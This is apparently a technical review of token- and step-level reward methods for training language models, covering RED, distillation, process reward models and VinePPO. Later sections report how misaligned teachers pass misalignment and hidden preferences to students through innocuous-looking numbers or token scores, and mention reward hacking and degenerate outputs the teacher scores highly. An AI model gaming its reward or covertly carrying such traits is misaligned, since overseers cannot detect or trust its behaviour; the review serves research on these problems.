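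In the main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained with a single reward in 69.3% of cases on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model. Much of the improvement may have come from giving rewards earlier. The average reward during this training was 5.78 with a single final reward and 6.55 when attention was used to spread the score over the tokens, but spreading it evenly gave 6.44. Attention made more of a difference on a smaller task, in which GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, giving 8.32 compared with 7.21 for the single reward and 6.60 for even spreading. When the reviews had to be longer, training with a single reward often collapsed, while training with any of the dense rewards, including the evenly spread one, stayed stable.

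### Following the score as the reply grows

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model on every unfinished version of the reply. Each token's reward is the change in score when that token is added:

rₜ = R(text including yₜ) − R(text before yₜ)

R is the reward model's score for the prompt and the reply so far. The table shows an example with invented scores, in which the prompt alone scores 0.

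| | The | train | leaves | at | nine | , | you | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after this token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Token reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

The first five rewards add up to 0.6 and the last three to −1.6, so the total is −1, the final score. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum is always the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, which is 0 here. This is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, with the reward model's score as the potential.

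Training on this reply may not make "nine" more likely, even though its reward is 0.3. If PPO adds up all rewards from "nine" onwards, it gets −1.3, which is the final score minus the score of 0.3 before "nine". The earlier score acts as a baseline. A well-trained critic would already provide one, so RED should help most when the critic is still poor. RED also avoids the bias of the attention method, because each token's reward depends only on the text up to and including that token.

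This may explain why RED works despite inaccurate token rewards. When Li and colleagues added random noise to them but kept the total for each reply the same, RED still did better than training with a single final reward. In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared the trained models with the supervised fine-tuned models they started from. The table shows the trained models' wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

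| Task and base model | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 56.5% / 41.5% | 65.5% / 32.5% |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 79.0% / 19.5% | 78.5% / 21.5% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.5% / 30.5% | 67.0% / 23.0% |

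RED greatly improved LLaMA-7B, the oldest model. Among the newer models, the only clear gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on summaries. On questions, RED raised the newer models' wins and losses by about the same amount and reduced ties, so they were hardly better overall. Chan and colleagues' attention method won less often than ordinary PPO on the questions, although it had done well on AlpacaEval.

### Why scores for unfinished replies are unreliable

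The token rewards in RED add up to the correct total whatever the intermediate scores are, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual rewards are right. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete replies may give unfinished ones any score. Its training loss compares only complete replies, so it doesn't constrain the score of a fragment such as "The train leaves at". Two reward models can therefore agree on every complete reply while one gives this fragment 0 and the other gives it −5. With the second model, RED would heavily penalise the opening words and then reward "nine" for raising the score again.

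Real reward models are less arbitrary than this, because the same parameters process fragments and complete replies. But a model trained only on complete replies may score a fragment as if it were a finished reply, and give it a lower score for ending abruptly. Wu and colleagues' toxicity scores are less affected by this problem, because a classifier can score a few complete sentences whether or not more will follow.

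Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on fragments too. For every length i, they add the loss

−log σ( r(first i tokens of y⁺) − r(first i tokens of y⁻) )

where y⁺ is again the preferred reply. A fragment inherits the verdict on its complete reply. If the two replies are "The train leaves at nine." and "The train leaves at nine, you idiot", the first five comparisons set identical fragments against each other and teach nothing. At the sixth, the full stop beats the comma.

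With enough varied data, the difference between two fragments' scores reflects how likely a continuation of one is to be preferred to a continuation of the other. These continuations come from the dataset, though, and the model being trained may continue the fragments differently. Rashid and colleagues used the scores to guide a model's choice of words without fine-tuning it. This worked better than guidance by a reward model trained only on complete replies, and about as well as fine-tuning with PPO or DPO.

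*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a fragment the score of its best possible completion. If insulting replies score −1 and others 0, "The train leaves at nine, you" still scores 0, because "you have an hour" could follow. "You" therefore gets a reward of 0, and if "idiot" comes next, it gets −1. Under the expected-score rule in the earlier example, they got −0.4 and −0.5. A token's reward therefore depends on whether the developer scores fragments by their best completion or their expected one, even when the score and probability of every completion are known exactly.

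### Sentences as a compromise

A complete sentence is easier to judge than part of one, and people can say what is wrong with it. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that scores the reply after each sentence and uses the change from the previous score as that sentence's reward. The model combines these rewards into one score for the reply and learns from ordinary choices between replies.

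If the sentence rewards were combined with equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel, as they do in RED, and would still not affect training. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the network learn a different weight for each sentence, so the intermediate scores affect the loss. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two replies higher, their 8-billion-parameter model beat a response-level one by 2.7% on average. Language models with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on its sentence rewards, also beat all the baselines on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

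Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide a reply's score among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They argue that a preference for a whole reply is a noisy signal, and that dividing it too finely amplifies the noise. They estimate how much a sentence matters by deleting single words from it and measuring how the reward changes. A bargaining formula turns these estimates into shares of the score, balanced so that no important sentence gets almost nothing. A small network, trained along with the language model, then sets the token weights within each sentence.

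In practice, these weights only adjust the advantage A of the whole reply:

Aₜ = A × [(1 − m) + m × clip(wₜ / w̄)]

Here wₜ is the token's weight, w̄ is the average weight, m sets how strongly the weights count, and clipping limits extreme values. Since no weight is negative, "nine" can get less blame than "idiot" in the rude reply but can't get credit. The method also lacks shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because it multiplies advantages by unequal token weights.

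With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with S2T-RLHF won 56.8% of comparisons with one trained on a single reward and lost 29.8%. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model won 58.1% and lost 28.4%. At a high learning rate, S2T-RLHF stayed stable, while rewards drifted below zero with both the attention method and SCAR, which splits the score among parts of a response by estimating each part's marginal contribution. Chen and colleagues present this learning-rate result as a single illustrative run.

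The results only partly support dividing rewards by sentence. Doing so made early training steadier than dividing rewards by token alone, but the token version reached a higher reward by the end. The token version also beat the full method in 41.6% of comparisons, compared with 35.4% for the version that used only sentences. Final quality seems to have depended more on the weights given to single tokens.

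### Token terms in preference losses

DPO avoids arbitrary scores for fragments because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1 at every position, which limits how the model can divide a whole reply's score among its tokens. A perfectly trained DPO model therefore contains an advantage for every token, whereas a reward model trained on the same choices might not.

Token-level DPO, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a term for how far the model has moved from the reference model ρ at each position. Its loss is

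−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/ρ(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/ρ(y⁻)) − β [D(y⁻) − D(y⁺)] )

with

D(y) = Σₜ Σₐ ρ(a | text before yₜ) log( ρ(a | text before yₜ) / π(a | text before yₜ) )

D(y) is a KL divergence summed over all positions in the reply. The inner sum covers every token a that could have come next, whereas the ordinary DPO terms use only the tokens that did. If β is 0.1, D(y⁻) is 5 and D(y⁺) is 2, the new term lowers the model's margin in favour of the preferred reply by 0.3. Training can recover this margin by keeping the model closer to the reference model on the rejected reply. It could also do so by moving the model further from the reference on the preferred reply, but a second version of the loss blocks the gradient through D(y⁺).

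The method is "token-level" only in that it controls how far the model moves at each token. Its only value signal is still a choice between two whole replies, and the added term doesn't identify which words made the rejected reply worse.

Reinforced token optimisation (RTO) makes more direct use of DPO's token values. It first trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's log ratios as token rewards for PPO. In practice, the DPO model's errors become part of the reward, whereas a perfect model would only redistribute the original reward among the tokens. Chen and colleagues object that RTO inherits the limitations of DPO's model of preferences, and that the extra stage complicates training.

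T-REG (Token-Level Reward Regularization) derives its token rewards from the language model itself. According to Zhang, it prompts the model for both good and bad answers and gives the most credit to the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two. This requires no separate reward model or critic. Zhang's survey incorrectly says that RED trains an extra probe, so its summary of T-REG may also contain errors. If T-REG works as described, its rewards can only reflect distinctions already present in the model's probabilities. If those probabilities don't reflect that "obviously" is condescending in "Nine, obviously", T-REG would give the word no special penalty.

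### What the comparisons measure

Most of these experiments measure win rates, average reward or speed of learning. Usually, a reward model or language model judges replies to prompts much like those used in training. Chen and colleagues also tested their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on other kinds of prompts without retraining it. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored S2T-RLHF's reply higher and how often it scored the rival method's reply higher.

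| Prompts | Against a single reward | Against attention-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 51.1% / 39.5% | 48.7% / 43.8% |
| Openings that tend to draw toxic text | 48.4% / 45.4% | 46.9% / 48.9% |
| Hateful language about groups | 46.6% / 43.4% | 42.4% / 46.4% |
| Adversarial requests | 52.5% / 43.4% | 52.5% / 41.4% |
| Another safety dataset | 53.5% / 45.3% | 48.7% / 48.1% |

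S2T-RLHF's lead over a single reward shrank on all four new kinds of prompt, from 11.6 percentage points to between 3.0 and 9.1. The judge only chose the better of two replies, so these figures don't show how often either model wrote something toxic or complied with a harmful request. S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds per training step, compared with 11.7 for a single reward. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so it is unclear whether the single reward would have caught up if given the same training time.

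Li and colleagues measured safety more directly when they tested RED with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The share of safe answers rose in four of five comparisons, though one of those increases was less than 0.1 percentage points. In the fifth, which used a variant of REINFORCE with a fixed balance between the two scores, the share fell from 44.2% to 37.0% while the helpfulness score rose. Dense rewards can also make a model more effective at pursuing a poorly balanced goal.

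Even fewer studies test how long the learned behaviour lasts. None of these comparisons fine-tuned the trained models further on new data to see whether the behaviour lasted longer after training with token rewards than with a single score for the whole response.

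## Can another model's probabilities serve as a value signal for every token?

Reward models trained on complete replies are unreliable on unfinished ones, but a language model is trained to predict the next token at every point in a text. If a model that writes politely is given someone else's reply, the probability it assigns to each token is how likely it would have been to write that token there. Developers can use these probabilities to score every token without anyone labeling the text.

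### A teacher that scores the student's words

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes a reply. A second model, the teacher, reads it, and each token gets the score

A = log π_T(token | earlier text) − log π_S(token | earlier text)

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose that after "The train leaves at nine," the student writes "you" with probability 0.40 and "from" with probability 0.60, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98. If the student writes "you", the token scores log(0.02/0.40) = −3.00. If it writes "from", the token scores log(0.98/0.60) = 0.49. The average over the student's choices is −0.90, which is the negative of a KL divergence:

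KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σₐ π_S(a) log(π_S(a)/π_T(a)) = 0.90

Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's tokens. Training a student to imitate the teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's tokens.

Differentiating the reverse KL gives two sums. One of them is the average of ∇log π_S, which is zero as usual. What remains is

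−∇KL = Σₐ π_S(a) A(a) ∇log π_S(a)

This is REINFORCE with each token weighted by A. In the example, the expected push on the logit of "you" is 0.40 × (−3.00 + 0.90) = −0.84. Once the two models agree, every score is 0, so the pushes stop.

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions of the method. The most common version scores only the token the student wrote. The other two compare the two models' probabilities for the most likely tokens or for the whole vocabulary, so they can lower the student's probability of "you" even when the student wrote "from".

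"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own text. A polite teacher would hardly ever write "nine, you idiot", so a student that only imitates the teacher's text gets little practice in recovering from a rude start. In on-policy distillation, the student gets this practice whenever its own text starts rudely.

The score measures how much two models disagree about a token, not how much harm the token does. If both models give "idiot" a probability of 0.5 after "nine, you", the word scores 0, although it completes the insult. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a real example in which a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong lines of reasoning but not the wrong answer, which was predictable by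 then. The company's training code also weights each token by its own score alone, so "you" gets no extra penalty for the words it leads to.

### Copying is cheaper than searching

Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the original. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. When trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics problem, the student nearly matched the teacher's performance.

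These savings apply to copying a policy that already exists. In the second comparison, the teacher was trained with the same reinforcement learning that distillation appears to beat. Thinking Machines accepts this point and describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut to them once someone has found them.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found that distillation made a student's correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems it could solve. With one teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But after extra attempts and a manual check of the solutions, the researchers found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. Both teachers in this comparison were trained from the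 student's own starting model through reinforcement learning, so they may have had little new to teach, and a teacher with a different background might add more.

Training failed in another pairing, of a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Yet even before training, the teacher had given higher scores to the student's overlong, repetitive answers. A plausible reason is that repetition is easy to predict. The token that starts a loop may score −3, but the thousand tokens that follow score close to 0, so the answer's average is high.

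Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour high probability. Cui and colleagues show that this guarantee is weak because a model can write well and still be unreliable at evaluating text unlike its own. Excluding answers that reached the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points.

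### The same model as its own teacher

A developer without a stronger model can use a copy of the student as the teacher and give the copy extra text to read. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), this text is either feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, or a correct solution from another of the student's attempts. The copy rereads the original attempt with this text in its context, and each token's score is the change in its probability. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The negative scores fell on the few tokens that set the end of the range.

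On a set of programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also compared three levels of detail in the scores, using the same feedback for each. Scoring the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked best, followed by scoring one token at each position, then averaging the scores over the whole response. Even the averaged version beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the information in the feedback and part from the more detailed scores.

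The method depends on the model's reading comprehension. It clearly beat GRPO with larger models, helped only slightly with small ones, and did worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reduces the teacher's influence by using its disagreement only to set how much each token counts, not the direction of the update.

The extra text can also be a written principle. Suppose a model gives "you" a probability of 0.40 in the rude reply, but only 0.02 after reading "Treat every passenger with respect". The score is again −3.00, and training moves the instruction's effect into the model's parameters. But if the instruction leaves the probability at 0.40, the score is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that earlier work on context distillation used behavioural guidelines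 in this way, but trained the student on text the teacher had written.

### What the student forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues used worked examples as the extra text. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, their 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time without an example and every time with one. The perfect score is expected because the example answers the same question, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases they checked by hand. The model with the example stayed closer to the original model than one fine-tuned on the examples did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When they trained one model on three tasks in a row, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with supervised fine-tuning, performance on each task fell as soon as training on the next one began.

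Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after training on programming problems:

| Training | Programming | Average of four other tests | Creative writing, one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

Self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting best, but it beat GRPO by only 0.6 points on the other tests, and all three methods made creative writing worse.

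Distillation can also restore abilities that a model has lost in fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the earlier version of the model raised that score to 83%, and knowledge of the documents rose from 36% to 41%. A developer could try to restore lost polite behavior in the same way, if they still have a copy of the model from before the loss.

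### Beam's safety teacher

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training in a model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one teacher for reasoning, programming and tool use, and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It first fine-tuned the student on data from both teachers. The student then generated its own responses, and one of the two teachers scored each response over the full vocabulary. The training used no other reward.

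The first teacher did the scoring for all mathematics and code tasks, and the second for all safety tasks. For tasks such as instruction following, either teacher was equally likely to do it. The merged model roughly matched its teachers. On one programming benchmark it scored 67.1 against the first teacher's 62.2, and on another it scored 40.2 against 43.4.

The safety teacher had learned from written principles. A model with Reflection's safety policy in its prompt wrote reasoning and answers, a judge removed the bad ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy. The teacher trained on the results without being given the policy. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

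| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of the safety teacher | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Merging by distillation | −4.4% | +9.9% |

If each change is relative to the stage before, the merged model kept a net gain of about 3.5% in refusals and lost only about 1.6% in harmless compliance. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. This is a better balance than the safety teacher had, but it also shows that the student didn't fully match that teacher, even though the teacher scored every safety task. The student may have stayed partly at its starting behavior, or training with the other teacher may have affected how it handled safety tasks.

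Reflection also worried that the student might behave like one teacher or the other depending on the prompt's style, which it calls "split-braining". The company hid hard reasoning problems in casual conversation and found no significant drop in reasoning performance. But models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. The reverse case, a harmful request inside what looks like a programming task, is a more important test for safety. The safety training did include tasks with tools, but the reasoning experiment can't show how well that training generalized.

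### Preferences hidden in numbers

A teacher's probabilities reflect all of its training, including effects the developer doesn't know about. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an extreme case they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher told to love a certain animal continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything but such numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining answers then sometimes names the same animal as its favourite. Misalignment passed to students in the same way, through numbers, code and written reasoning.

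Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, and a simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose both start from the same parameters and training has moved the teacher's by a small step Δ. On any text, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

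Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the text is about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the original theory covers only a single step and doesn't guarantee the same for longer training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with different initial parameters, training data or architecture. The students still picked up some preference for the animal, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, but the preference was usually much weaker. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model ended up with a stronger preference than any control model, typically by 35 percentage points. When the initial parameters and the order of the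 training data differed, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

Findings conflict on how easily the effect occurs in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on known as a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it with full training in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, which doesn't conflict with Tang and colleagues' result. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, close to its starting rate of 8.9%. It is also unclear whether such a student has acquired a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that tests with favourite animals can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to think of them.

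### Harmless text, harmful scores

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the trait transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens, and masking those tokens mostly removed it. A person reading the lists of numbers would see nothing wrong with a 7 in place of a 4. Finding the positions requires comparing teachers, so the developer has to suspect the right trait first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to search for transmitted traits without knowing them in advance.

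In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the text it trains on. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether this protects the student from a teacher's misalignment. They trained teachers to be misaligned using one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, then had them teach a well-behaved 8-billion-parameter model on harmless prompts. Before distillation, the student gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

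| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 28–32% |

When the prompts were general, the teacher's scores alone passed on more misalignment than its filtered text did. In a separate test, Askin and colleagues removed every misaligned reply the student wrote before it could affect training, but the student became just as misaligned. Even when the training text was the correct reference answers to the mathematics problems, a misaligned teacher's probabilities raised the rate of harmful answers to 21.8%.

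Conversely, an aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's good behaviour even when the text came from the harmful data that had misaligned the student. The same passage can therefore improve or corrupt a model depending on which model scores it. In these experiments, the choice of text mainly affected how much the student learned, while the teacher determined which kinds of task the misalignment spread to.

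With full probabilities, part of the hidden signal is easy to see in the scores rather than the text. Tang and colleagues tuned teacher models to favor bears and had them score students' continuations of ordinary documents, after removing passages that mentioned the animal. The teachers ranked words related to bears among their ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained when teacher and student shared a base model.

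Testing the teacher's behaviour helps, but it isn't a complete check either. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to train the teacher to prefer bears. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students picked up much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer.

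## Do step-by-step rewards work better than outcome rewards, and are they easier to game?

A teacher model's probabilities show how much its prediction for a token differs from the student's, but not whether the token is right. In mathematics, developers can check correctness directly by having a program compare the final answer with the known one, or by having a person read the solution line by line and mark the first mistake. Researchers have therefore tested finer-grained rewards most thoroughly on reasoning tasks.

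An outcome reward scores the final result, and a process reward scores the steps that led to it. Suppose a model is asked, "A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 180 km at 60 km/h. When does it arrive?" A sound solution divides 180 by 60 to get 3 hours, then adds 3 hours to 9:00 to get 12:00. The model might instead write "180 / 60 = 4 hours" and then "9 + 4 = 12". The two mistakes cancel, so an outcome reward gives this solution full marks, while a process reward can penalise it.

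### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

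To create the process labels, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions written by the model. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. A process reward model was trained to predict these labels. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether the final answer was right, also gave a score after every step. At test time, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

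Some models were also trained with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which they generated many solutions and then trained on those with a correct final answer or a high score from a reward model. Some models started from five worked examples in the prompt, and others from fine-tuning on about 7,000 human-written solutions.

| Starting point | Reinforcement learning on | Choice between solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
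|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Five examples | Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | None | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
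| Human solutions | Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues contrast the error rates of 12.4% and 3.8% in the last column. They conclude that sound reasoning requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. However, the model with the 12.4% rate was given only five worked examples, while the one with 3.8% was trained on thousands. A model trained first on human solutions and then on final answers had a rate of 3.7% when a reward model chose between its solutions. The human solutions are also a kind of process feedback, since they show every step, and they seem to have mattered more than the step labels. The error rates are also uncertain, since the 3.8% would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters saw it,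 and 7.1% if one rater was enough.

The outcome reward model did so well partly because its scores agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. A false step usually leads to a wrong answer, so over many solutions it mostly gets negative labels, even if a few lucky solutions get positive ones. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a similar effect. It rewards a model for correctly judging whether a solution's final answer is right, and reports that the model also gets better at checking the steps. This should work best when the steps determine the outcome, and less well when mistakes can cancel each other out.

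### Step labels make better judges

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) returned to the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mainly chose solutions that their current process reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because these exposed the model's mistakes. In a simulation, choosing solutions at random needed 2.6 times as much data.

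"Let's Verify Step by Step" scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps was correct. On 500 test problems, the process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome model's training set was about ten times larger.

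For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label: the large model's label for each step up to the first mistake, its label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels also beat the final-answer check, because the check rewards right answers with wrong reasoning. Step labels therefore beat answer checking partly because the large model judges the whole solution more accurately, and partly because step labels show where the first mistake is.

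The benefit carried over to new exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, the large process reward model was right on 72.9% of the 234 questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting.

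Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels produce a better judge for picking from a fixed model's solutions, where the only mistakes to detect are the ones that model makes. Training a model on the judge's scores is a harder test, because reinforcement learning changes the model in whatever direction raises its score, including towards mistakes that the judge misses.

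DeepSeek did not use process reward models to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It reported that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that neither automatic nor human labelling of steps works well enough at scale. It also warned that using a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better, and that retraining the reward model takes additional resources. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers. For mathematical problems, it rewarded R1 for correct final answers.

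### Finding a step's value by experiment

A developer can also score steps without a learned judge. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2025) replaces PPO's critic with sampling. As Zhang describes it, the program stops partway through a solution and has the model finish the problem K times from there. The share of correct answers estimates V, the expected final score from that point.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the point before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from the point after it. V falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step's credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

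Zhang gives a slightly different formula, which subtracts V before the step from the solution's actual final score. In this example, the credit is then +0.25 if the solution turns out right and −0.75 if it turns out wrong. Since a quarter of the continuations succeed, the average is again

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × (−0.75) = −0.5

The two versions agree on average, but Zhang's formula gives a bad step a positive weight when the response recovers by luck. Also sampling continuations after the step removes that source of noise but takes more compute.

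Eight continuations still give only a rough estimate. In the example, the standard error is about 0.15 for each value and about 0.22 for the difference between them. That is precise enough to detect a step that at least halves the chance of success, but not one that lowers it by five percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. A solution with 20 steps already needs 160 continuations, eight from the start and eight after each step except the last. Scoring each of 1,000 tokens separately would take 8,000.

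This credit also depends entirely on the final score. The values cancel when the credits of successive steps are added, as in potential-based shaping, so the method contains no independent judgement of the reasoning. In the train problem, the line "180 / 60 = 4 hours" might lower the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.1. If the model then writes "9 + 4 = 12", the chance rises to 1 and the false addition earns a credit of +0.9, although a person marking the steps would reject both lines.

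Automatic step labels can have the same flaw. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that Zhang also describes, marks a step as "correct" if enough sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. The label therefore records whether the model can still reach the right answer after the step, which often but not always means the step itself is correct.

### Credit as a causal comparison

Such an experiment measures credit in Zhang's causal sense. For a step a, it is

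Δ = E[ R(with a) − R(with a′) | same state before the step ]

where R is the final score and a′ is an alternative drawn from a stated set of options. VinePPO compares the step with the average of what the model would write at that point, which gives −0.5 in the example. If the comparison is with one particular step from which 7 of 8 continuations succeed, the credit of the same step is 0.25 − 0.875 = −0.625.

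The "same state" condition is easy to overlook when the only record is text. Zhang proves that text, actions and outcomes may not determine whether a step's credit is positive or negative. Suppose an agent books tickets on a website that shows one of two layouts at random. The agent sees the layout, but the log doesn't record it. The agent always presses button A on the first layout and button B on the second, and every booking succeeds.

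The website could work in at least two ways. If A works on both layouts and B works only on the second, choosing A over B raises the average chance of success by 0.5. If B works on both layouts and A works only on the first, choosing A lowers it by 0.5. The logs are identical in both cases, so a judge who reads only the logs can't tell which button deserves more credit, however many bookings they contain. To find out, someone has to restore the same page and press the other button.

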